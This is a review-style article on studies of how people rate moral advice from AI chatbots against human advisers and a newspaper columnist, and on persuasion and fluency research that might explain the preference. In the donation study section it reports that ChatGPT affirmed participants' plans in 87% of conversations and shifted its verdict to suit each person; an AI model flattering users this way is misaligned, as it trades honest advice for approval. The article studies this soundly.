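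According to The Decoder, Dillion and colleagues also found that GPT-4o used more moral and more positive words than Appiah. This may explain part, but not all, of its advantage. Positive wording is mostly style. The tie on compassion in the undergraduate study suggests that GPT-4 gained little from warmth there. GPT-4o may well have gained more, since a reply to somebody with a personal problem leaves more room for encouragement than a judgement on a robber.

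Moral words are harder to classify because each may add a reason or just relabel one already given. The right to autonomy in GPT-4's robbery passage could be either. Counting words would also miss a duty that a columnist discusses at length without using the word "duty".

The result on nuance is the most surprising, because if good prose raised every rating, it should have raised nuance as well. The ratings fit two explanations. Raters may have told the qualities apart and seen that GPT-4o's advice was no more nuanced than Appiah's. Or Appiah's advice may have been more nuanced, and GPT-4o's style made up the difference.

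Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI claims, doubts that such ratings can rank advisers at all. He told Scientific American, in *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, that someone who reads a dilemma quickly may have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah has thought about for a long time. He thinks it "wrongheaded" to assume that the average of such quick judgements is more reliable than Appiah's own. This is a problem even if style has no effect on ratings, because a careful adviser will sometimes reach an unexpected conclusion, and quick readers may prefer the substance of a more familiar one. But Marcus's objection does not show that Appiah's advice was better.

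Christian Terwiesch, a co-author of Meincke and colleagues' study of the same column, told Scientific American that the appeal of a model's moral advice is hard to separate from its delivery. He thinks a persuasive adviser can also persuade people that the advice is good.

### Live advice about a real donation

Both of these studies asked people to judge finished texts. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people talk to an adviser about a choice of their own, with real money at stake. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of the prize to keep and how much to give to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity. Before deciding, some discussed the choice in a text chat with OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5, others discussed it with another participant assigned to give advice, and a control group got no advice.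 After exclusions, the study had 572 participants, including the human advisers.

People who had talked to ChatGPT rated their adviser much more highly than people who had talked to a human. The average trustworthiness rating was 5.64 out of 7 for the AI and 4.35 for the humans, a gap of 0.92 standard deviations. The gaps were 0.91 for how convincing the advice was and 0.89 for its quality. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.9 means a randomly chosen person with an AI adviser would give a higher rating than one with a human adviser about 74% of the time.

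ChatGPT wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, about eight times the human advisers' 64.5, even though conversations with humans lasted longer (5.2 minutes against 4.1). Participants with an AI adviser asked more questions about the facts and ethics of the decision and more often asked outright for advice, which may account for some of the extra words.

Many of the AI's extra words had content. Maier and his co-authors had a language model code each conversation for a list of features, and checked its coding of a tenth of the transcripts against a research assistant's. The odds that an adviser gave reasons for a recommendation were about ten times as high for the AI as for the human advisers, and the odds of sharing facts about the charity were nearly four times as high. Some of the human advisers gave only short, low-effort answers. Participants who trusted ChatGPT more may have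 been responding sensibly to better advice.

ChatGPT was also more agreeable. It affirmed what the participant planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers, and advisers in both groups almost never challenged the participant outright. People may rate an adviser more highly for telling them what they want to hear, but this is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Among participants with an AI adviser, those who found it more agreeable trusted it only slightly more, with a correlation of 0.22.

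Despite the high ratings, average donations did not differ by a statistically significant amount. People gave £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person, and £30.40 with no advice. The study could still have missed an effect. Based on a rough calculation from the reported figures, ChatGPT's effect on the average donation, compared with no advice, could plausibly be anywhere from a £10 reduction to a £1 increase.

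When advisers suggested an amount, ChatGPT's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90. With suggestions this similar, we would expect the two groups of advised participants to donate similar amounts, however much people preferred one adviser. Even a true difference of zero between the groups therefore wouldn't show that well-liked advice has no influence. A better test would have ChatGPT recommend a much larger or smaller sum than the human advisers.

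ChatGPT might have done so without its conversation partners. When Maier and his co-authors asked it directly to make the donation decision, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation it evidently adapted to what the participants had in mind, so its verdict depended on whom it was talking to. A study of fixed answers to fixed dilemmas would not reveal this.

### What each design leaves uncontrolled

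Aharoni and his co-authors did not match the passages exactly in length because they wanted GPT-4's answers to stay close to what it normally writes. That is sensible for finding out what people will prefer in practice, but it means that differences between the students' and GPT-4's answers in length, vocabulary, organisation and number of reasons could affect the result. The researchers propose matching length more closely in future, or even replacing the written answers with illustrations. The published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes GPT-4's advantage to the uncontrolled differences in style.

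In the comparison with Appiah, the two advisers differed in tone, moral vocabulary and the kind of text they were writing. A magazine column has to interest thousands of readers who do not share the letter-writer's problem, and it carries its author's voice. Some people will find that voice less helpful than a direct reply, whatever they think of the advice. The comparison also included only one human expert. Using 50 dilemmas makes the result more reliable for Appiah, but other ethicists could do better or worse.

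The raters in that study did not know in advance that some of the advice came from an AI, but The Decoder reports that they could often identify it. If raters can recognise an AI's style, hiding the source does not fully prevent their attitudes to AI from affecting their ratings. They may rate the advice higher if they admire chatbots, or lower if they distrust them.

Maier and his co-authors told participants truthfully whether they would talk to a person or a chatbot. Everybody with an AI adviser believed this, but only 64% of those with a human adviser did. The main results were the same when the researchers looked only at conversations in which the participant believed it, so suspicion of the human advisers doesn't explain the gap, but expectations about AI still could. To measure rationality, the researchers asked how logical and objective participants had expected "the algorithm's"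 or "the human's" judgement to be, and the AI had its largest lead, 0.98 standard deviations, on this measure. Some of that lead may reflect a general belief that algorithms are logical, which people could hold before reading any advice.

The live study also has the largest differences in length and effort. The human advisers were other participants who had no special knowledge of the charity and had to type their replies while somebody waited. A human adviser with the same facts, more time and a reason to try hard might have closed much of the gap, whether or not they wrote like ChatGPT.

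## Does the preference for AI moral answers survive a change of style?

The AI's lead was small or absent in the studies that brought its style closer to the human's. This isn't strong evidence that raters had been responding to the writing, because one team's rewriting probably cut some of the AI's reasons, and another team's instructions may have improved GPT-4's advice as well as its prose.

In June 2024, soon after Aharoni and colleagues published their results, a commentator in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, suggested that structure, word choice and length might have revealed which answers came from GPT-4, and called for experiments that vary the style.

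### The published reply

*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* appeared in November 2025 in *Scientific Reports*, which had also published the original study. The abstract restates the original study's design and results but does not describe the evidence for the causal claim in the title.

To test whether wording drives the preference, researchers would have to reword the original passages without changing the reasons, then ask new raters the same questions about virtue and intelligence. If GPT-4's lead disappeared, wording would explain the preference.

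### Rewriting GPT-3.5's answers

*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) came fairly close to testing this, but with older models and a different question. It used 60 scenarios from the psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues. Some are not moral dilemmas, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. The "impersonal" dilemmas involve harm at a distance, such as diverting a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. The "personal" dilemmas involve direct harm, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

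Thirty people answered each scenario with a yes or no and a short justification. Garcia and co-authors also collected 30 answers per scenario from each of two OpenAI GPT-3.5 models, davinci-002 and the more advanced davinci-003. They discarded answers with no clear verdict, such as "it depends".

New participants, most of them in Britain, then read about 46 answers each, one at a time. For each answer, they guessed whether a person or an AI had written it and said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification. The agreement score is 1 if they agreed with both, 0.5 if they agreed with one and 0 if they agreed with neither. Unlike Aharoni's raters, these participants knew from the start that some answers came from an AI. They also earned five cents for each correct guess.

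The researchers changed the style by having davinci-003 rewrite davinci-002's justifications. They told it to keep the meaning, use simple language, summarise each justification in one or two sentences of under 120 characters, and make occasional spelling mistakes. They also gave it three real human justifications to imitate. The model put in too many mistakes, so the researchers corrected about a fifth of them. The rewritten answers then matched the human ones in average length and number of typos.

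Separate groups of 76 or 77 participants each saw one set of AI answers mixed with the human ones. They identified the source correctly 71% of the time in the davinci-003 set and 64% in the original davinci-002 set. With the rewritten answers, accuracy fell below 60% but stayed above chance.

AI answers drew more agreement than human answers only in personal dilemmas. The table below gives the gap in agreement for those dilemmas in standard errors. A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, and a gap of about two or more standard errors usually counts as statistically significant.

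| AI answers | Gap between AI and human answers | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| davinci-003, original | 4.2 | Yes, in favour of the AI |
| davinci-002, original | 1.9 | No |
| davinci-002, rewritten | 0.9 | No |

Garcia and co-authors conclude that rewriting made participants more neutral, and that linguistic quality probably affects how acceptable people find a moral judgement. But participants had no significant preference for davinci-002's answers even before the rewriting. They did clearly prefer davinci-003's answers, but nobody rewrote those. This weakens the inference considerably, because the study never tested whether changing the style of clearly preferred answers would remove the preference.

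The researchers report a significant difference among the three sets, but that test includes davinci-003. The relevant comparison is between davinci-002's answers before and after rewriting. A rough calculation from the published statistics, assuming the three groups varied about equally, suggests that the human answers moved slightly ahead after the rewriting and that the total change was about two standard errors. That is borderline significant and would probably not remain significant after the correction for multiple tests that the researchers apply elsewhere. The rewriting may well have reduced agreement with the AI, but the evidence is weak.

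### What the rewriting removed

Even a clear drop in agreement would be hard to interpret, because a 120-character summary has little room for reasons. In one of Greene's dilemmas, a parent must decide whether to kill a son to save the rest of the family. One of davinci-002's answers, more than 300 characters long, argues that human life is inherently valuable and that nobody should have to choose whom to sacrifice. An invented rewrite that follows the prompt might read, "its never ok to kill your own child, every life is valuble". This version is shorter, plainer and misspelled, but it also omits the second reason, so if a participant agreed with it less, either the style or the missing reason could be responsible.

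Garcia and co-authors checked the rewrites for length and typos, but they report no check that the rewrites kept the original reasons. An automatic check might not have helped much, judging by *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025). In that study, human annotators rated from 1 to 5 how well morals written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B fitted their fables. The researchers also used BERTScore, which estimates how similar two texts are in meaning, to compare each moral with the traditional one.

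The annotators were fairly satisfied, with average ratings between 3.66 and 3.83, although the similarity scores were low. Ratings and similarity scores were only weakly correlated, at 0.28 to 0.35 depending on the model. The models may sometimes have drawn a different lesson that fitted the story just as well. In other cases, BERTScore may have given a low score to the same lesson in different words, and if so, it could also give a low score to a faithful rewrite. A careful human reader is therefore still needed to check whether a rewrite has kept the moral point.

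### Verdicts, typos and guesses about the source

The preference for davinci-003 may have had little to do with its prose. Half of the agreement score depends on the yes-or-no verdict, and in personal dilemmas davinci-003 approved of harming one person to save several less often than the human respondents did. Participants often rejected such trade-offs too, so davinci-003 may have scored higher on agreement largely because it gave the more popular verdict.

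The vocabulary of the answers supports the same conclusion. Garcia and co-authors trained a program to predict agreement from the words in each justification. Words about costs and benefits, such as "lives", "save" and "deaths", predicted disagreement, while "murder" predicted agreement. These words partly reflect the scenario, since some dilemmas are more about killing than others, but they also reflect the position the writer took. The researchers did not sort the answers by moral position, and they acknowledge that this makes moral agreement hard to separate from language.

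The results for other scenarios also count against a simple preference for AI prose. Both models wrote longer answers than people did and rarely made spelling mistakes, yet participants agreed more with people in the non-moral scenarios and had no significant preference in the impersonal dilemmas. There was also no significant difference among the three sets in either kind of scenario, so davinci-002's answers apparently did little worse there without their polish. Style could still matter more in personal dilemmas, where the stakes are higher and the choice is harder, but that is a narrower claim than the one in the published reply's title.

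Garcia and co-authors directly tested the effects of length, typos and first-person wording. Participants tended to attribute longer answers to AI, and answers with typos or first-person wording to people. But none of the three features significantly predicted agreement in either original set, and only first-person wording did in the rewritten set. The paper's abstract contradicts these results by including length and typos among the cues that influenced agreement.

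These null results are informative, but they do not rule out an effect of length. Most of the longer answers in the original sets came from the AI, so comparing long answers with short ones also partly compares AI answers with human ones. Raters may have liked the length of the AI's answers but disliked something else about them, and the two effects could have cancelled out. With so few participants, an effect of only a few percentage points, which is typical of chatbot arenas, could also have gone undetected.

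Style might also affect agreement indirectly, through participants' guesses about the source. In the two original sets combined, participants agreed more with answers they thought a person had written, regardless of who had written them. The gap was about half a standard deviation in personal dilemmas and slightly larger in non-moral scenarios. Participants may have taken typos and first-person wording as signs of a human writer, and then judged the answer more favorably.

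The causation could also run the other way. Somebody who likes an answer may decide that a person wrote it, especially if they expect chatbots to be bad at ethics. Garcia and co-authors did not assign these beliefs at random, so their data cannot separate the two directions of causation.

If recognising an AI makes people less sympathetic to its answers, the rewriting would have raised the AI's ratings by hiding the source, but may also have lowered them by making the answers shorter and clumsier. A small overall change in ratings could therefore mask a larger effect of style.

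The models are also old. Garcia and co-authors call their results a snapshot of the GPT-3.5 generation and note that later models write much better moral justifications. They expect the bias against answers people believe are AI-written to outlast the other findings, because it concerns attitudes to AI in general, but they say this needs testing too.

### Matching GPT-4 to a newspaper columnist

Meincke and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write like a professional instead of making its answers worse. They compared its advice with Appiah's on 20 dilemmas from his column, all published after the model's release, so GPT-4 could not have seen his replies in training.

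In *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, Terwiesch and Meincke (2023) told GPT-4 that it was an ethicist with a very specific writing style, asked for three or four long paragraphs in the first person, and included one of Appiah's replies as an example. They revised the prompt repeatedly, without judging the quality of the advice, until GPT-4's replies were close to Appiah's in length and paragraphing. GPT-4's replies averaged 323 words and Appiah's 343.

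GPT-4 had a slight length disadvantage of 0.03 by the proportional formula that Li and his co-authors used for Chatbot Arena, so length cannot explain a preference for GPT-4 in this study.

GPT-4's replies scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah's on the seven-point scale when raters judged the usefulness of one reply at a time, a difference that chance could easily explain. When raters chose between the two replies, they picked GPT-4's 57% of the time, which was barely statistically significant.

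The same small preference for GPT-4 could produce both a tie in the ratings and a win when people choose between two replies. The plausible range for the difference in ratings runs from 0.16 standard deviations in Appiah's favour to 0.30 in GPT-4's. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random GPT-4 rating would be higher than a random Appiah rating between 45% and 58% of the time, a range that includes the 57% who chose GPT-4's reply. Choosing between replies is also the more sensitive test because the same person judges both replies to the same dilemma, whereas differences between generous and harsh raters add noise to separate scores.

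The next table shows the choices by group. The plausible ranges are the 95% confidence intervals from the regressions by Meincke and his co-authors, converted to win rates.

| Raters | Choices | Chose GPT-4 | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people recruited online | 517 | 59.6% | 53–67% |
| MBA students | 263 | 51.3% | 43–60% |
| Academics and clergy | 110 | 55.5% | 34–75% |
| All | 890 | 57% | 50–64% |

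Only the lay people had a clear preference, but the figures do not support the conclusion that better-trained readers were less swayed by GPT-4's prose. The difference between lay people and MBA students is small enough to be chance. Only 11 experts made choices, so the result is imprecise, and experts in general might choose GPT-4 anywhere from a third to three-quarters of the time. The 11 also included both clergy and academics, who may well want different things from moral advice.

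There is also no simple link between careful reading and a preference for Appiah. Terwiesch and Meincke report that the experts spent a median of 39 minutes on the choice task, the lay people 29 and the students 23. The students, though quickest, came closest to an even split. Gary Marcus's worry that hasty readers undervalue Appiah's advice may still be right about individual dilemmas, but the differences between these groups do not support it.

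Meincke and his co-authors then ran a larger experiment with 642 participants, who each considered five of the same dilemmas. Those who saw both replies without names preferred GPT-4's 53.7% of the time. This group made about 1,060 choices, so the margin of error is at least three points. The result suggests that lay readers do prefer GPT-4's replies, but by less than in the first study, where the figure was nearly 60%.

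### How closely did GPT-4 match Appiah's style?

Meincke and his co-authors argue that keeping the style consistent lets them compare quality alone. This is fair for length and layout, but one of the dilemmas shows how different the prose could still be. In it, a man wonders whether to confess to his spouse of ten years, a doctor who works long hours, that he has hidden a trust fund that pays him $25,000 a month.

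GPT-4's reply gives a good reason for telling the truth, which is that the doctor might have chosen to work less if they had known about the money. But the reply is heavily padded with phrases like "ethical quandary" and "chasm of mistrust", and it ends with "Trust in that love as you navigate this difficult terrain." The sample of Appiah's writing in the prompt is much drier. He asks whether a parent's plan to disinherit children who marry outside the faith is wise or decent, and answers, "I fear that it is neither."

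Few readers would confuse these two voices, although raters told the researchers that they could not tell the human advice from GPT-4's. GPT-4's reply to the trust-fund dilemma is also warmer. It praises the man for leaning towards honesty and reassures him that his partner's love does not depend on his wealth. Some of the 57% could reflect a preference for that warmth, because the researchers controlled length and format but not tone.

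The sample reply may also have given GPT-4 a way of analysing problems along with a style to copy. In it, Appiah consults an expert on Jewish law, separates what is wise from what is decent, and considers whether the threat amounts to coercion. The prompt may therefore have improved the substance of GPT-4's advice while narrowing the gap in style. If so, the result would overstate how good GPT-4's advice is without such a sample.

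Comparing this study with the one by Dillion and her co-authors doesn't isolate the effect of style either. In theirs, GPT-4o outscored Appiah on most qualities with no attempt to match the length and format of his answers. In this one, GPT-4 was given a sample of his style and only tied with him on usefulness. Matching his style could have removed part of the AI's advantage, but GPT-4o is also a newer model, and the raters in the two studies judged different dilemmas and answered different questions.

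A chatbot's advice doesn't have to match the style of human advice for people to like it. Howe and co-authors compared ChatGPT with professional advice columnists in 2023, and Garcia and colleagues cite that comparison among the studies in which people found ChatGPT's responses more balanced and empathetic than human advice. Meincke and co-authors note that earlier work without a sample reply had produced results similar to those of their first study.

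### Agreement, usefulness and virtue

Part of the disagreement between these studies comes from what participants were asked. Style can have only a limited effect on agreement as Garcia and co-authors measured it, because someone who thinks it is wrong to push a person off a bridge will reject a "yes" however well the writer defends it. Good prose might persuade that person to agree with the justification, but that is only half of the score. It is therefore unsurprising that typos and length had no visible effect on agreement, and this result is little evidence of whether they affect judgements of quality.

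Style can legitimately count for more when raters judge usefulness. In the trust-fund dilemma, two replies could both recommend confessing, and the man might find one more useful because it is clearer or gives him the courage to confess. A rater asked which reply is more useful can therefore be right to choose that one for its wording.

The original study also asked about the writer's virtue and intelligence, which neither Garcia's team nor Meincke's did. Style could therefore explain much of GPT-4's 65% win rate on intelligence even if it has almost no effect on agreement. So the published reply could be right about the students and GPT-4 without contradicting either later study.

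The human writers also differed. Garcia's respondents were ordinary people recruited online, who answered 60 scenarios each and had little reason to polish their justifications, while Appiah is a professional writer. A style that gives an AI an advantage over them may give it none over him, and might even count against it. So the effect of matching style depends on whose style the AI has to match.

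The preference also depends on what raters know about the source. In their larger experiment, Meincke and his co-authors showed one group the same pairs with truthful labels. That group chose GPT-4's advice 46.8% of the time, seven percentage points less than the group that saw no labels. People were assigned to the groups at random, so this is better evidence than Garcia's that knowing the source changes the judgement. In a third group, 72.6% said before reading any advice that they would rather hear from a human expert than from an AI such as ChatGPT.

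A style that raters recognise as AI-written can have the same effect as a label, so rewriting the advice in a more human voice could raise its ratings even if it reads less smoothly. A blind comparison of the original and the rewrite would not separate this benefit from the effect of the prose itself. In the experiment with labels, a seven-point shift turned a narrow win for GPT-4 into a narrow loss.

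## Why would a longer or smoother text make a moral view seem better?

Psychologists have two explanations for why people might rate a longer or smoother text higher when the substance is the same. Readers may count arguments instead of weighing them, or they may take ease of reading as a sign that a text is true or good. There is reasonable evidence that readers with little at stake sometimes count arguments. The evidence that ease of reading changes moral judgements is much weaker, and most of it comes from experiments on fonts and colours.

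### Counting arguments

In 1984 the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo had undergraduates read either three or nine arguments, either strong or weak, for making students pass an exam before they could graduate. The researchers told some students that the exam would start the next year, and others that it would start in ten years, after they had left.

*論拠の質と数は区別しよう*, a Japanese summary of the experiment, reports that among students who thought the exam was ten years away, the number of arguments affected opinions but their quality did not. Among students who might have to take the exam, quality mattered and number had no overall effect. Extra arguments made a strong case more persuasive to them and a weak case less so.

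Petty and Cacioppo explain such results in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*. People want correct opinions but cannot examine every message. Someone who hears about a tax reform might work out their own taxes under the new rules, or might just trust the minister who proposed it. When people lack the motivation or ability to think a message through, they rely more on cues such as the speaker's expertise or the number of arguments. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) had already found that the speaker's expertise swayed students with little personal stake in the issue, while the quality of the arguments swayed those with more at stake.

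*Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Preisler, 1985) describes the rule of thumb "length implies strength". In the study, length had little effect on readers who could easily recall relevant knowledge.

An answer can seem to give many arguments when it gives only one. In the case of the brother's loan, an adviser might write that the family needs an accurate picture of the money, that good planning depends on full information, and that decisions made without the facts often go wrong. A reader counting reasons would find three, but a careful reader would notice that they are nearly the same. Simple repetition can also make an argument more persuasive. In three experiments, people who gave a message little thought were more persuaded by both weak and strong arguments when they had seen them twice.

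An article from the Rotman School of Management describes a study closer to moral judgement, in which people imagined being jurors and read one, four or seven arguments from each side. The more arguments the prosecution gave, the guiltier participants thought the defendant was, and extra arguments helped the defence too. But good evidence ought to influence a juror, so participants may have been responding to the strength of the arguments as well as their number.

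Chaiken (1980) found that six arguments persuaded involved readers more than two did, but made no such difference to uninvolved readers. Both her study and Petty and Cacioppo's found that involved readers pay attention to content, but Petty and Cacioppo found that the number of arguments did affect uninvolved readers.

*Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, a later study, compared three arguments with nine and found no significant overall effect of number. The researchers made some students care about the topic by letting them vote on their own final exam questions. Uninvolved students may still have judged by the number of arguments, since averaging them with the involved students could have hidden this, but the result suggests that we shouldn't expect a large effect everywhere.

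More arguments can also make people wary. The blog post *How Every Extra Argument Raises Your Expertise and Their Guard* summarises five experiments, with more than 3,000 people in total, in which extra arguments made the writer seem more expert but also increased resistance. GPT-4's ratings show a slightly similar pattern, since its lead over the undergraduates was wider on intelligence than on trustworthiness. However, its passage on the gunpoint robbery gives at most one more reason than the student's, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

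Petty and Cacioppo chose the strong and weak arguments for their experiment based on a preliminary survey, so "strong" meant only that similar readers had found an argument convincing. Even raters who think hard about moral advice may therefore reward the reasons that people like them find convincing, which are not necessarily the best reasons.

### Do raters of moral advice have enough at stake?

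A paid rater who reads a stranger's dilemma seems to have little at stake, much like a student who hears about an exam ten years away. The rater will not have to follow the advice or live with the consequences, and usually earns the same whichever answer they pick. If so, the number of apparent reasons in an answer should affect their ratings. This is an inference, because the experiments on argument counting concerned campus policies and imaginary trials, not advice about other people's lives.

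There are reasons to doubt this explanation. People can care a great deal about a moral question that does not affect them, and some raters put in effort. The lay people who compared GPT-4's advice with Appiah's, for example, typically spent about half an hour on the task. Raters may also know enough to judge the arguments. Most adults already have a firm view about armed robbery, so Wood and her co-authors' result suggests that length should matter little there. It could matter more in an unfamiliar case, such as how to handle a parent's money after the parent is diagnosed with dementia.

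The size of the difference matters too. Petty and Cacioppo compared three arguments with nine, a far larger gap than the difference in length between GPT-4's passages and the students'. ChatGPT's advice about a donation was much longer than the human advisers', but the participants were deciding how to use money they might really win, so they had more reason to consider the advice carefully.

### Does easy reading make a statement seem true?

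Processing fluency, or ease of reading, can come from clear print, familiar words or simple sentences. A reader may notice the ease without noticing its cause, and take it as a sign that the statement is true.

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, changed only the colour of text to test whether statements that are easier to read seem truer. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some were in colours that were easy to see, such as blue or red, and others were in colours that were harder to see, such as yellow. The students judged the easily visible statements true more often than chance, and the others at about chance.

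The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations. If the judgements followed a bell curve, a clearly visible statement would seem truer than a less visible one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if colour made no difference. In a 2010 meta-analysis of 70 studies, Dechêne and colleagues found that repeating a statement has a much larger effect, of about half a standard deviation.

Even this small effect may not be reliable. In *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online experiments that showed people statements in high or low colour contrast. People read the high-contrast statements faster but were no more likely to believe them. An unexpected switch to easier text made no difference either. After combining their results with published studies, they concluded that the effect may be less robust than psychologists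 had thought.

Research on rhyme is more relevant to AI answers because rhyming changes the words themselves. In *The Keats heuristic*, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) asked people to judge the accuracy of unfamiliar sayings in either a rhyming version, such as "Woes unite foes", or a plain one, such as "Woes unite enemies". People judged the rhyming versions more accurate but found both equally easy to understand, so it is doubtful that ease of understanding was the cause. The researchers suggest that people partly judge a statement's truth by its beauty.

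Their follow-up, *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), compared rhyming sayings such as "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" with versions that didn't rhyme, in this case one ending in "unmasks". Rhyme again made sayings seem more accurate, but less so when the researchers cautioned people to separate a saying's poetic qualities from its meaning. The sample was about 100 people, according to Coglode's *Rhyming statements that you hear, they are seen as more sincere*. Mirrored word order may have a similar effect. PsyPost's *Expressions such as all for one one for all* reports that people find phrases with this pattern more accurate than paraphrases that break it.

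The rhyme experiments make it plausible that the neat, balanced sentences chatbots produce gain some undeserved credibility, even though chatbots seldom give moral advice in rhyme. The experiments don't show how much of this effect would remain in several paragraphs, where readers also have reasons to consider.

### Fluency and moral wrongness

*Easy on the mind, easy on the wrongdoer* (Laham, Alter and Goodwin, 2009) is the best-known test on moral judgements. The blog post *The Deceptiveness of Sin* (2009) quotes its description of the method. Participants read six short stories, three in an easy-to-read format and three in a harder one. One was about a man who punches another in a bar, and another was about a family that eats its dead dog. People judged an act less wrong when its story was unexpectedly easy to read than when it was unexpectedly hard. Laham and his co-authors attribute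 the difference to easy stories making acts seem better, not to hard ones making them seem worse.

Nadarevic and Kroneisen (2020), in *Easy on the mind, easy on the wrongdoer?*, tried to repeat this in five studies with a total of 694 participants. They varied the background behind the text in two studies, the font in another two and the spaces between words in the last, and they included breaches of convention as well as moral wrongs. None of the studies reproduced the effect, but participants' emotional reactions to the stories strongly affected their ratings. Five failures across three ways of making text hard to read are better evidence than the original experiment, so legibility probably does not change moral judgements much.

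Some researchers have found the opposite. *Fluency and the perceived ethicality of corporate social (ir)responsibility* (Grolleau, Mzoughi and Wright, 2022) reports three experiments in which people judged corporate wrongdoing less unethical when the text was harder to read. The effect appeared only among people who scored high on moral relativism, and it did not appear for companies' good deeds. Grolleau and his co-authors suggest that difficult text makes people think more carefully, which weakens their first emotional reaction.

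Laham and his colleagues' finding fits a different account, in which easy reading feels pleasant and readers transfer some of that feeling to the act being judged. Between them, the two accounts could explain either result after the fact, so fluency is a weak basis for predicting how people will respond to a new kind of text, such as an AI's moral advice.

Another difference is that people in these experiments rated the act they read about, whereas raters of AI advice rate an answer. Suppose GPT-4's condemnation of the robber is pleasant to read. The reader might think better of the answer and rate it higher. But if the pleasant feeling attaches to the act, the reader might think the robbery less wrong, find the condemnation too harsh, and rate the answer lower.

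If a study displays both answers in the same way, a preference for the AI answers could come from differences in vocabulary and sentence structure, but not from fonts or colours. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency*, a review of the research, treats fluency from wording and fluency from visual presentation as separate kinds. Some later work suggests that ease of understanding the meaning affects judgments of truth more than ease of seeing the letters. If so, wording could have a larger effect than the experiments on colour imply.

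### Polish and long words

AI answers may not feel easier to read. They usually have correct grammar and clear organisation, which should help, and crowd workers penalise bad grammar heavily. But GPT-4's phrase "perpetuates a cycle of addiction and harm" takes more effort to read than the student's point that the robber hurt an innocent man.

In 2006 the psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer found that needlessly complex words make a writer seem less intelligent. But GPT-4 had its biggest lead over the students in ratings of intelligence, which suggests that the main effect of its formal vocabulary was not to make its passages harder to read. Perhaps raters did not find its words needless, or its reasons and organisation more than made up for them.

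Oppenheimer's finding also suggests that some of the AI's style loses it votes. GPT-4's reply to the man with the hidden trust fund, which used the phrase "chasm of mistrust", might have done better against Appiah's in plainer words. A study that compares the AI's usual prose with human prose would not show this, because it measures only the combined effect of the polish and the ornament.

### How people see AI moral advisers

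In *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked what makes people think a chatbot is morally capable. They surveyed 758 people, mostly students in Malaysia, who imagined asking a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude about a personal dilemma, for example one involving abortion, consent or a conflict with religious beliefs. Participants then rated how human-like, lively, likeable and intelligent such chatbots seemed. They also rated the chatbots' agency (the ability to act independently and with intention) and morality (the ability to tell right from wrong).

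The results below come from a statistical model that estimates each association while holding the other ratings fixed. A coefficient of 0.2 means that people who rated one quality one standard deviation higher rated the other 0.2 standard deviations higher.

| Perceived quality | Association with agency | Direct association with morality |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 0.15 | 0.01 (not significant) |
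| Lively | 0.33 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Likeable | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.21 |
| Intelligent | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.20 |
| Agency | – | 0.28 |

People who found chatbots human-like or lively tended to see more agency in them, and those who saw more agency tended to see more morality. The combined association through agency was small, at 0.04 for human-likeness and 0.09 for liveliness. Likeability and intelligence were linked directly to morality. Liew and co-authors suggest a halo effect for likeability, in which a good impression of one quality spreads to unrelated ones.

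In their discussion, Liew and co-authors include smooth communication among the human-like qualities associated with agency. However, before the analysis they removed the questionnaire item about whether chatbots "communicate smoothly and elegantly" because it did not fit well with the other items, so the survey provides no evidence about smoothness.

The questionnaire study provides little evidence about how people respond to particular advice, because participants did not read any. All the ratings came from one questionnaire, so participants who like chatbots in general may have rated everything highly. A belief that AI has agency also cannot explain much of GPT-4's lead over the undergraduates, because almost none of the raters in that comparison suspected that a machine had written GPT-4's passages.

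### What the studies of AI advice have tested

The moral studies have tested parts of these explanations, mostly incidentally. Length did not significantly predict agreement in Garcia and co-authors' study, and GPT-4 narrowly beat Appiah without writing more. Neither result rules out argument counting, because a short answer can contain more reasons than a long one.

To test directly whether raters count reasons, researchers would have to add weak or repeated reasons to an answer and see whether its rating rises. They would also have to vary how much the raters had at stake, because in Petty and Cacioppo's experiment that determined whether the number or the quality of arguments mattered.

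The evidence on fluency is just as indirect. Garcia and co-authors found no effect of typos, and GPT-4 beat students whose grammar had been corrected, but both results concern only mistakes, and a well-spelled answer can still be tiring to read. To find out whether ease explains the preference, researchers would also need to know which answers felt easier to read, without assuming it was the AI's.

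## Do raters reward confident moral advice or hedged advice?

There is very little direct evidence on whether raters prefer confident or hedged moral advice, because the main studies never changed how sure an answer sounded while keeping its verdict and reasons the same. People often take confidence as a sign of knowledge, which should favour confident advice, but many moral questions are contested, so a hedged answer may seem fairer. On factual questions, answers that sound sure tend to get better ratings, at least until a mistake is found.

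### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that stocks given a 70% chance of rising rose about 70% of the time. The other was overconfident and gave more extreme estimates than the results justified. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser.

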